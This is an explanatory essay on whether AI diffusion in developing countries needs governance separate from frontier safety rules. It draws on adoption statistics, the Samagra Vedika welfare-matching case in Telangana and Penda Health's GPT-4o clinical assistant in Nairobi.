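# Does AI diffusion in developing countries need its own governance model, separate from frontier safety rules?

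## What frontier safety rules cover and what diffusion policy covers

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, company commitments and public bodies meant to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies build. Frontier safety rules are laws, commitments and tests aimed at those companies and at severe risks such as weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They became central to international discussion in 2023, when Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, the first of a series.

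Most developing countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They import and adapt models or use simpler systems, and their governments tend to ask for access, skills and protection from local harms. What they want is usually called diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across a country's firms, public services and households. Diffusion policy is whatever a government does to speed that spread and keep it safe. Much of it is capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use, test and regulate AI. Researchers and governments disagree about whether this work needs its own governance model or should be governed together with frontier safety.

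### From the developer to the person affected

Suppose a ministry of agriculture opens a phone line that answers farmers' questions about crop disease using an AI model trained by a company abroad. A local software firm pays to use the model over the internet, or downloads it if it is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone can run or change it without the developer's control. The firm then handles adaptation, which means changing the model or the work around it to fit local languages, data and practice. The ministry is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. In other cases the deployer might be a clinic or a bank. A farmer then decides whether to spray a field based on the answer.

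Frontier safety rules apply mostly at the top of this chain, before a local firm uses the model. The developer tests whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives the people testing it. An AI safety institute, a government-backed body that studies the risks of AI models (some now use other names), may also test the model. The developer's safety framework is its written policy on which test results would lead it to add safeguards or hold the model back. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment from a body that the General Assembly set up in 2025, found that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. The developers set those thresholds themselves, without standard evaluations or outside verification.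 Some laws require disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

After release, the developer can still monitor for illicit requests, at least while the model runs on its own servers, but it has almost no means of stopping misuse if the weights are open. Incident duties also apply after release, and not only to frontier companies. The United Nations panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. Such a provider could be a small firm selling a narrow product. Incident reporting is therefore one of the few existing tools that could carry information from the bottom of the chain back to the top.

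Diffusion policy applies closer to where AI is used. The ministry can use its procurement contract to require the supplier to test the phone line in the languages farmers speak, and to reserve the right to switch it off. A sector regulator, here the agency that approves pesticides, can decide what advice an automated service may give and who is responsible for mistakes. Governments and donors can fund training, local-language data and computing power, or negotiate cheaper access to models for local firms.

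Supplying the model is only an early step. The United Nations panel describes a sequence from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and then economic outcomes, and holds that access creates no economic value by itself. Adoption needs skilled staff, usable data and changed routines. In the panel's example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The screening saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to give them follow-up treatment. A useful system also does not have to contain a frontier model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing economies adapt "small AI", meaning affordable systems for specific tasks, to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models.

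Drawing on her work at Research ICT Africa, Liz Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. The two correspond roughly to the two ends of the chain. Model risk comes from what a model can do, wherever it is used, while deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the institutions and people where it is used. Her examples of deployment risk include a credit score that quietly shuts informal workers out of borrowing and an automated welfare system with no route of appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm, because the harm depends on the lender or the welfare office.

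The line between frontier safety and diffusion policy is not always clear. Orembo counts language failures as a deployment risk, citing machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Yet the weakness is in the model. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training or testing models, however many people speak them. A clinic can discover such a failure and work around it, but fixing the model takes the developer, or someone else with the weights, the data and considerable skill.

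### The gaps in adoption and computing power

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) is the best-known comparison of AI adoption across countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, based on Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for device markets, internet access and population. InfoQuest, a Thai news agency, summarizes the figures for the second quarter of 2026 in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026). Both use "Global North" for wealthy industrial countries and "Global South" for most others.

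| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap has grown in percentage points. But use has grown by about a quarter in both the North and the South since early 2025, so use in the South has stayed at a little over half of use in the North (last column, calculated from the others).

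Most of the obstacles Microsoft names predate AI. Electricity reaches 98.1% of people in the North and 88.9% in the South. For internet access the figures are 90.1% and 65.7%, and for basic digital skills 70.1% and 48.2%. Frontier safety rules address none of these. But Microsoft also attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to better performance in local languages, noting that ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after OpenAI released a model that was substantially better in Korean. If that is right (the evidence is only that the surge followed the release, and Microsoft sells AI products), then developers' training choices can affect a country's adoption just as a government skills programme can.

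These numbers are also limited to people who choose to use a generative AI product. This matters for governance because automated systems affect other people too. A street trader who is refused credit because of an automated score isn't counted, and may never learn that a computer was involved.

Computing power is far more unevenly distributed. According to the United Nations panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China held 15%, and the rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91% of all notable models. A country could plausibly close much of its adoption gap with power lines, phone connections and teachers, but hardly any developing country can expect to close the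 gap in computing power on its own. The panel suggests that countries may have to form coalitions to pool data, money, energy and computing power.

### The argument for a separate track

The case for governing diffusion apart from frontier safety rests on four premises.

1. Frontier safety rules bind a few developers, nearly all of them in two countries.
2. In countries that import AI, most harm arises in deployment.
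3. The tools for one problem do not reach the other. A weapons test gives no information about whether a welfare office hears appeals, and a procurement rule in one ministry does not stop a dangerous model from being built.
4. Joining the two costs developing countries access to AI, or attention to their own problems.

Gordon LaForge, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, comes close to this argument in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (2024). He argues that countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", or missing out on AI's benefits in farming, health and education. Addressing one worry can worsen the other. Licences for models, or monitoring bodies with heavy reporting requirements, might suit Brussels or Beijing, but he warns that in Nairobi or Brasília they could stifle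 start-ups, slow adoption and even create new risks to human rights.

Missed use is also hard to see. An incident database can record a wrong diagnosis, but not one that nobody made because the clinic never got the software, so governance built on incident reports will tend to undercount the benefits lost to caution. That is a reason to want an institution whose job is to identify those losses. Looser safety rules would not have delivered every missed benefit, though. The Indian eye patients needed the care network as well as the software, and relaxing the rules would not have supplied one.

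The premise about developers is the most secure, given the figures on models and computing power, but it describes only where models are first developed, and they are later used elsewhere. Dean Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months. If so, a ministry that buys only cheap models is getting capabilities that were at the frontier about a year earlier, with whatever safeguards the developers did or didn't build in.

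It is plausible that most harm arises in deployment, but nobody has counted well enough to establish it. Orembo lists kinds of harm but doesn't count them, and the United Nations panel concedes that evidence on AI's effects comes disproportionately from rich, English-speaking settings. Better counting would not remove a further difficulty, which is that a country can suffer from a model nobody there deployed if a criminal abroad uses it to attack the country's hospitals or tax office. Such attacks might be rare compared with everyday exclusion from credit but still cause much of the damage.

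The argument is weakest in its claim about tools. The claim holds for the welfare office but much less well for fraud. Ball imagines an AI agent that carries out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police pursuing each case afterwards would be overwhelmed, whereas the developer could have made all of them harder to commit. The United Nations panel gives a developing-country example, in which an AI-powered scam in East Africa might run through mobile money in a local language, a pattern that safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit. The developer is able to build safeguards against such a scam, but it needs the knowledge that people in East Africa have.

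Developing countries have little voice in the common forums on AI governance. LaForge cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023, of which two-thirds originated in the United States, Europe or China and 7% in Latin America and Africa. The United Nations panel adds that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major AI governance discussions. Developing countries might not gain by leaving the common forums, since decisions about frontier models would still affect them. LaForge, who does not propose that they leave, wants them at minimum to have a prominent say in setting the agenda of existing global forums. He would prefer an Equitable AI Development Forum that would also invest in shared data and computing power, train officials and help finance local firms.

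### Rival positions

Other writers reject one premise or another, and they do not agree on which.

In the Brookings Institution commentary *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that safety does not reduce adoption in developing countries, because people take up technologies they trust and investors prefer predictable rules. Their leading example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, which spread partly because its institutional backing and security reassured users. They contrast it with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. They treat the plant as a case of ignoring local risks.

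Both examples concern safety at the point of use. M-PESA's safeguards were put in place by its deployer, so they support spending on security in banks and ministries but don't show that capability tests in California help anyone in Kisumu. The paper's cybercrime evidence is more relevant to frontier models. A ransomware attack in 2022 hit more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP, and AI that helps attackers could make such losses larger or more frequent. The paper also puts the cost of cybercrime to African nations in 2021 at both $4.12 billion and 10% of GDP, which cannot both be right because the continent's GDP is in the trillions. If the paper is right about the trend, even a finance minister with no interest in AI safety as such has a direct interest in what frontier developers test for.

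Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns, but objects that "safety" has come to mean model risk alone. As a result, she argues, a welfare decision that cannot be appealed is treated as a development or rights problem, and safety institutes never look at it. She would widen the term to include deployment. She proposes a regional safety institute working through the African Union, because 54 countries cannot each build one, and wants its evidence to feed into international benchmarks and scientific assessments. The wider definition is appealing because work labelled "safety" attracts money and ministers' time. She does not discuss the danger that a single agenda covering both pathogens and credit scores could neglect whichever has the weaker lobby, which at present is credit scores.

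Ball thinks an agenda that wide is not achievable for now. He considers a general-purpose regime unlikely to be possible because AI has too many uses and spreads too quickly to small actors, whereas regulators can easily identify a few large firms. He proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify frontier developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. For harmful uses, he relies mainly on enforcing existing law after the fact. He accepts that some uses should be assessed in advance, but fears that a general requirement would burden firms throughout the economy with paperwork without clarifying what responsible use is.

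Ball's argument has much in common with LaForge's worry about importing heavy rules. But Ball is writing about the United States, and ordinary law works only as well as the institutions that apply it. Orembo points out that safety frameworks tend to assume functioning courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press strong enough to expose failures. Where those are weak, leaving deployment to ordinary law may mean leaving it unregulated. A developing country that liked Ball's division of labour would first need capacity-building to create many of the institutions that ordinary law depends on.

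"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change societies over decades because people and organisations absorb any general technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that help diffusion and build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to keep powerful models in few hands because they think this would be hard to enforce and would probably concentrate power. "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", published the same year by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the slow timetable.

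AI use has spread quickly by historical standards, but unevenly. According to the United Nations panel, more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. In the Global South, however, about five in six people of working age had not used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, because of gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. A developing country could therefore face attacks that use rapidly improving models long before it has adopted enough AI to defend itself. This strengthens the case for resilience, but makes it harder to justify resilience as a substitute for frontier control.

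### Three arrangements and four questions

These positions imply different institutions. A separate track would give diffusion and capacity-building their own bodies and agreements, and LaForge's forum would be part of that track. A single regime would cover frontier safety, diffusion and capacity-building under one set of rules and bodies. The European Union's AI Act goes some way towards a single regime. One chapter covers developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for developers of the most capable ones, and another places duties on those who deploy high-risk systems. However, the Act is mainly about risk and leaves most capacity-building to others.

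Linked tracks keep different rules for developers and deployers but connect them through shared testing, incident reports, funding or conditions of access. Orembo's language suggests a single regime, but her proposed regional institute is closer to linked tracks because it would test imported models and send the results to those who set international benchmarks. Ball does not fit neatly into any of the three approaches, since he would organise frontier governance but create no special track for diffusion.

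We can decide among them by asking the same four questions about actual deployments, access restrictions and international programmes, but not through arguments this general.

1. Who could have prevented the harm or secured the benefit? A deployer or local regulator acting alone is what the separation argument predicts. If the developer had to act as well, separation starts to look costly.
2. Would a frontier safety rule have changed the outcome? This means a rule of the kind that exists or that someone has seriously proposed, properly enforced, and not an ideal rule that would have caught everything.
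3. What local capacity was needed? The answer might be a court, a nurse with time to check an answer, or a team able to test a model in Yoruba, and these call for quite different kinds of help.
4. Did one track impose costs or benefits on the other? A safety restriction that cuts off a hospital is a cost. A local test that exposes a fault in a model used everywhere is a benefit, and one that a separate track could easily lose.

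## Welfare records in Telangana: harm without a frontier model

Telangana, a state of more than 30 million people in southern India, uses a system called Samagra Vedika to check whether welfare claimants are eligible. The system links records from as many as 30 government databases into one profile of each resident. An Indian company, Posidex Technologies, built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a Pulitzer Center investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that the state tried it on food rations in 2016 and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The software uses machine learning only to judge whether two records describe the same person. This case should favour governing local uses of AI separately from frontier models, if any case does.

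The benefit at stake is the ration card, which lets a household buy grain far below the market price. One couple in the investigation could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. Losing the card would cost them up to 468 rupees a month, a little under $6.

### How the matching works

A family in Telangana does not qualify for a ration card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, if a member has a regular job, or if its yearly income exceeds 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. To apply the vehicle rule, the state has to compare its list of ration cards with its register of vehicles. The two lists don't share an identity number, so the state has to match them mostly by names and addresses, which clerks write in many ways. Amnesty International (2024), which spent a year trying to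 audit the system, gives the example of a man who might appear as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one database and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, so a search for identical names would miss him.

Software for this task, known as entity resolution, usually works in stages.

1. It cleans the records and sorts them into groups that might plausibly match. Telangana had more than 380 million records, which makes about 72 quadrillion possible pairs, far too many to compare one by one.
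2. Within each group it compares pairs of records and gives each pair a score for similarity. Telangana appears to use name and address together with date of birth, phone number and father's name, where a database has them.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and gathers all of that person's records into one profile.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the eligibility rules. If the profile contains a car, the software marks the household as ineligible.

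If the threshold is low, the software will link Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to Syed Hyder Ali, who owns a car. If it is high, a car owner whose name a clerk misspelt keeps his subsidised rice. Better data would reduce both errors, but with the same data, the state can reduce one only by increasing the other. Amnesty explains that developers often put a financial cost on each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest total. The state loses money when a rich family keeps its card but saves money when a poor family loses one, so the calculation will favour a low threshold unless somebody counts the harm to the poor family. Nobody outside the government and the company knows where they set the threshold.

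### From a wrong match to a lost ration

The software confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner. His widow, Bismillah Bee, is 67 and peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad. The state cancelled the family's card in 2016, took more than four years to process her application for a new one, and rejected it in 2021 because of the car. With help from ASEEM, a local charity, she traced the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials accepted that the algorithm had made a mistake but then rejected her again, saying her family earned too much. The Pulitzer Center investigation found this to be untrue.

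Formally, a person made this decision. Officials had to consult Samagra Vedika before ruling on an application, but they could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Only officials who disagreed with it had to justify their decision. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that officials in several states said they reject anyone the algorithm marks as rich, on the grounds that people lie about their wealth and the algorithm finds it.

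Families had no warning that they would lose their ration cards. *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* (The Caravan, 2020) describes two households that learned of their cancellations from the ration shop. An anonymous civil supplies department official admitted that the law required a notice but said that sending one was impractical with so many cancellations.

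Outsiders also struggled to examine the system. Reporters requested the source code and data formats under India's Right to Information Act, but the state refused, saying the company had rights over them. The Act allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest outweighs the commercial harm, but Amnesty notes that the authority never weighed the two. Officials eventually showed one reporter a quick slide show but refused to hand over a copy. Amnesty's researchers tried to test EntityMatch, the commercial product underneath Samagra Vedika, by feeding it invented records and studying the results, but gave up because access cost too much.

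### How many families

The number of ration card cancellations most often attributed to Samagra Vedika is too high. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), for example, attributes 2 million deletions since 2016 to the technology. In a June 2020 affidavit, the state told the Telangana High Court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 cards since 2014. According to The Caravan's account of the affidavit, 1.171 million of those cancellations were in 2014, two years before the system existed. That leaves about 690,000, and some of those had other causes. For example, the state cancelled Fatima Begum's card in 2016 because she had drawn no rations for six months. Her son says the family had tried to collect them, but the shop's machine did not recognise their fingerprints.

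The best evidence of error comes from a lawsuit over the cancellations. S. Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, brought the case, which reached the Supreme Court of India in April 2022. In *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), the court ordered the state to check in person every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. It also ordered the state's chief secretary to explain what checks officials had made before cancelling the cards. The order mentions neither Samagra Vedika nor an algorithm, so its procedural rule would apply equally to cancellations that clerks decided by hand.

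By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for rechecking and processed 205,734 of them. It approved 15,471, or 7.5%. This is not the algorithm's error rate, though it is sometimes read that way, because it covers only people who applied and mixes wrong matches with cancellations for other reasons. Some approved families may have become eligible only after losing their cards, and some rejected families, like Bee's, may have been eligible all along. The approvals come to 2.2% of the roughly 690,000 cards cancelled after 2014, but that figure counts every family not yet rechecked as rightly excluded. If the state approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 households in total would get their rations back.

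Officials have defended the system by citing its accuracy. The Reporters' Collective (2020) reported that the state's information technology secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, said in 2019 that he could produce anyone's digital footprint with about 96% accuracy. The government has also said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. Telangana now has 10,542,188 ration cards covering 33,996,239 people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026). If 1% of those households lost their cards because of false matches, about 105,000 families, or some 340,000 people, would be affected. At 4%, it would be about 420,000 families and 1.36 million people.

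Software with high overall accuracy can also be wrong about many of the families it flags. Suppose that 10 million households hold cards and 500,000 of them are ineligible. (These and the following inputs are invented, since the state has not published the real ones.) The software catches 95% of the ineligible households (475,000) and wrongly flags 1% of the 9.5 million eligible ones (95,000). It has classified 98.8% of all households correctly, better than the state claimed, yet one in six of the families it flagged were eligible. Anyone deciding whether to cancel cards based on the software's flags needs to know that fraction, which the overall accuracy figure does not show.

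Results also depend heavily on the underlying data. In Haryana, a northern state with its own system of family records, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 (70%) of the 63,353 pensioners removed through that system were eligible.

### The state's defence

Ranjan told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the old method of home visits depended on officials' discretion, which they misused, and led to corruption. He also said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found it very accurate, though the state has not released those tests.

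The problem he describes is real, and money spent on ineligible recipients could feed someone else. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* criticised Telangana's pension programme for checking too little. Officers had no way to compare applicants with land, vehicle or voter records, so the list of pensioners was unreliable. A national study by the central food department found people with cars, air conditioners and government jobs receiving free rations, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). In November 2026, the central government was preparing to remove ineligible cardholders nationwide.

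Matching does not address some of the leakage, however. The software also recorded Maher Bee's family as owning a car, although her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. She was removed from the list, and she buys ration rice at 10 rupees a kilogram from dealers who still divert it from the scheme.

More importantly, the defence justifies using the software to choose which households to visit, but not cancelling a card before the visit. Telangana has shown that it can separate the two steps. In 2025 the central government flagged 96,240 cards in the state as suspect, and *Telangana minister orders quick action on fake, old ration cards* reports that the civil supplies minister told district officials to prioritise checking them physically.

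### What would have helped

Checking households before cancelling their cards would probably have prevented the most harm. A visitor to Bismillah Bee's home would have found 13 people in three rooms and no car. The state had about 17,000 ration shops and cancelled 521,000 cards in 2016, the most in any year after 2014. That works out to roughly 31 households per shop, which weakens the usual objection that visits cost too much. Visits would bring back the risk of bribery that Ranjan described, but an official who visits only flagged households and has to record what he finds has less opportunity to take bribes than one who decides every case alone.

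A cheaper safeguard would have been a letter or phone message naming the car's registration number. Bee could then have challenged the match before she lost her rice, without having to investigate it herself. Notice alone would not have been enough, because when she eventually proved the error, the same office found another reason to refuse her. She also needed an appeal to someone outside that office, with a deadline for the decision and rations continuing in the meantime.

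Published error rates would have helped mainly people such as legislators and journalists, who could have asked why the state was cancelling cards if one in six flagged families, or one in thirteen, was eligible. But someone has to collect the numbers first, and the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution told India's parliament that it had no data on how many cards states had cancelled through electronic identity checks, a separate process that can also cut families off.

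Telangana's current plans would move the state away from most of these remedies. In May 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a Unified Card that would record every resident's benefits, backed by an AI-based profiling system. Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026) lists his aims as ending duplicate benefits, cutting bureaucratic delay and eliminating "human interface". Faster payments would help families who have waited years, but without a person in the process, there may be no one able to notice an error such as a record listing a rickshaw puller as a car owner. In July, ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Reddy to shelve the card. According to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026), they also wanted a public audit of Samagra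 Vedika, human review before any refusal, and compliance with the Supreme Court's order, which was by then more than four years old.

### Rules that need institutions behind them

That delay is relevant to Orembo's point that safety frameworks assume strong institutions. Her examples include transparency reports, in which a developer or deployer must publish what it knows, and risk tiers, which impose stricter duties on more dangerous uses. A report on wrongful cancellations achieves little unless a newspaper publicises it and a court acts on it, and a "high-risk" label achieves little unless a regulator has the power and skill to inspect the software.

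India has a free-information law, a national auditor, investigative reporters and a Supreme Court willing to rebuke a state government, yet redress was still slow and partial. In May 2020 the Telangana High Court ordered the state to reissue cards cancelled without notice. Three months later, two families named in the case still had none. The High Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the pandemic lockdown had ended, and the Supreme Court revived the issue a year later. In November 2023 the High Court found Maher Bee eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. The state did not distribute new cards on a mass scale until July 2025, which the civil supplies minister described in South First's *No bribes, no brokers* as the end of an 11-year wait. Orembo is right that disclosure is not enough, but the institutions she has in mind can exist and still work only in part. India's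 restored rations to thousands of families, but did so years late and mostly for those who knew to apply.

Frontier safety rules would have changed none of this, because a test for help with weapons or cyberattacks would have found nothing in a program that compares names. The state could have prevented most of the harm without any developer's help, since a visit before cancellation catches a bad match whatever the matching threshold. It needed inspectors, an independent appeals office and legal aid. There is also no sign that frontier rules made matters worse by raising the system's cost or delaying its use. Telangana fits the case for separate governance on all these points.

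The Telangana case fits less well with the idea that developing countries need a track of their own. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. If a rich country with strong courts can fail in much the same way, AI deployment is poorly governed everywhere. The European Union's AI Act already treats software that decides on public benefits as high-risk, and a similar rule would suit Telangana as well as the Netherlands, provided someone in Telangana could enforce it.

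Some shared testing could also be useful, even with no frontier model involved. Posidex has built similar platforms for other Indian states, so the same weakness in matching names could affect ration lists in several places. Amnesty had a test designed but could not afford the software. A well-funded laboratory with access to the software could test it once, on names from each region, and give every state the results.

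## An AI assistant in Nairobi clinics: making a frontier model safe in use

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult on GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's most capable models in 2024 and which Penda cannot retrain. AI Consult sends a clinician's notes to the model and warns the clinician if the notes suggest a mistake. In Telangana the state could have prevented most of the harm without a developer's help, but Penda depends on OpenAI for broad medical knowledge. OpenAI, in turn, does not know which drugs and tests a Nairobi clinic has.

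Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice and often has no specialist to consult. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She got an alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the others are seldom wrong.

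### When the software interrupts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. It runs whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the electronic record: the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's servers, which return a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

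Penda adapted the model entirely through its prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The prompt describes Kenya's disease patterns, summarises the relevant clinical guidelines and Penda's own procedures, and gives examples of what should get each colour. Kenyan doctors who reviewed the previous version had found errors that showed why local detail matters. The model had read "FGC", shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It had also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

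Much of the remaining work was on timing. Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and did not want to take it back. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice has to arrive before the patient leaves. Red alerts about incomplete medical histories appeared so often that Penda relaxed their threshold, but it kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

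The previous version required clinicians to press a button to ask for help. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of that version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. They recommend alternatives to a button because overconfident clinicians tend not to ask for help.

### Fewer errors in the notes

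From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. (The total is 39,579, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

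In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI, compared with 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%. Almost half of the visits with AI still contained a treatment error by the graders' standard, which counts faults such as a missing follow-up plan.

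These results depend on written notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who gave the same treatment but explained it better could therefore have received a better grade. The graders also agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

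OpenAI paid for the study, chose the graders, and helped analyse and report the results. All the authors worked for OpenAI, Penda or Nairobi County. Random assignment and blind grading limit how much those interests could have distorted the comparison, but they do not correct for the choice to grade notes, which favours a tool that improves notes.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients. Patients are also imperfect judges of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%).

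### The same model, used better

During the first month of the study, the induction period, Penda trained clinicians at the start but did little to make them act on the alerts. It then began what the paper calls active deployment. The table gives the reduction in errors in each period, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | Induction period | Active deployment |
|---|---|---|
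| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Penda's main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded alerts but didn't show them, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first the share was 35 to 40% in both, so showing clinicians the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then appointed respected colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. It also persuaded them to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40%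 among the rest.

Taken at face value, the results imply that about two-thirds of the eventual reduction in treatment errors, and 60% of the reduction in diagnostic errors, came only with active deployment. Coaching may not explain all of that gain. During the induction month, Penda also fixed faulty alerts and cut the average response time to under three seconds, and clinicians had time to get used to the tool. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, and the benefit for choice of tests was slightly smaller in the second. But the model itself did not improve. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

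During the induction month, an infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and later died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the software did not yet display alerts reliably or record who had acknowledged them.

### A trial of patients' health

Penda's clinics then hosted a larger randomised trial to test whether patients did better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes the trial, which included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, who enrolled between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death.

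Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. The 23% decrease in failures reported by Michigan Public is the adjusted figure, not a fall in the raw rate.

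The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at the health nonprofit PATH, which sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The clinicians working without the tool may also have been unusually good. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some of them had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool.

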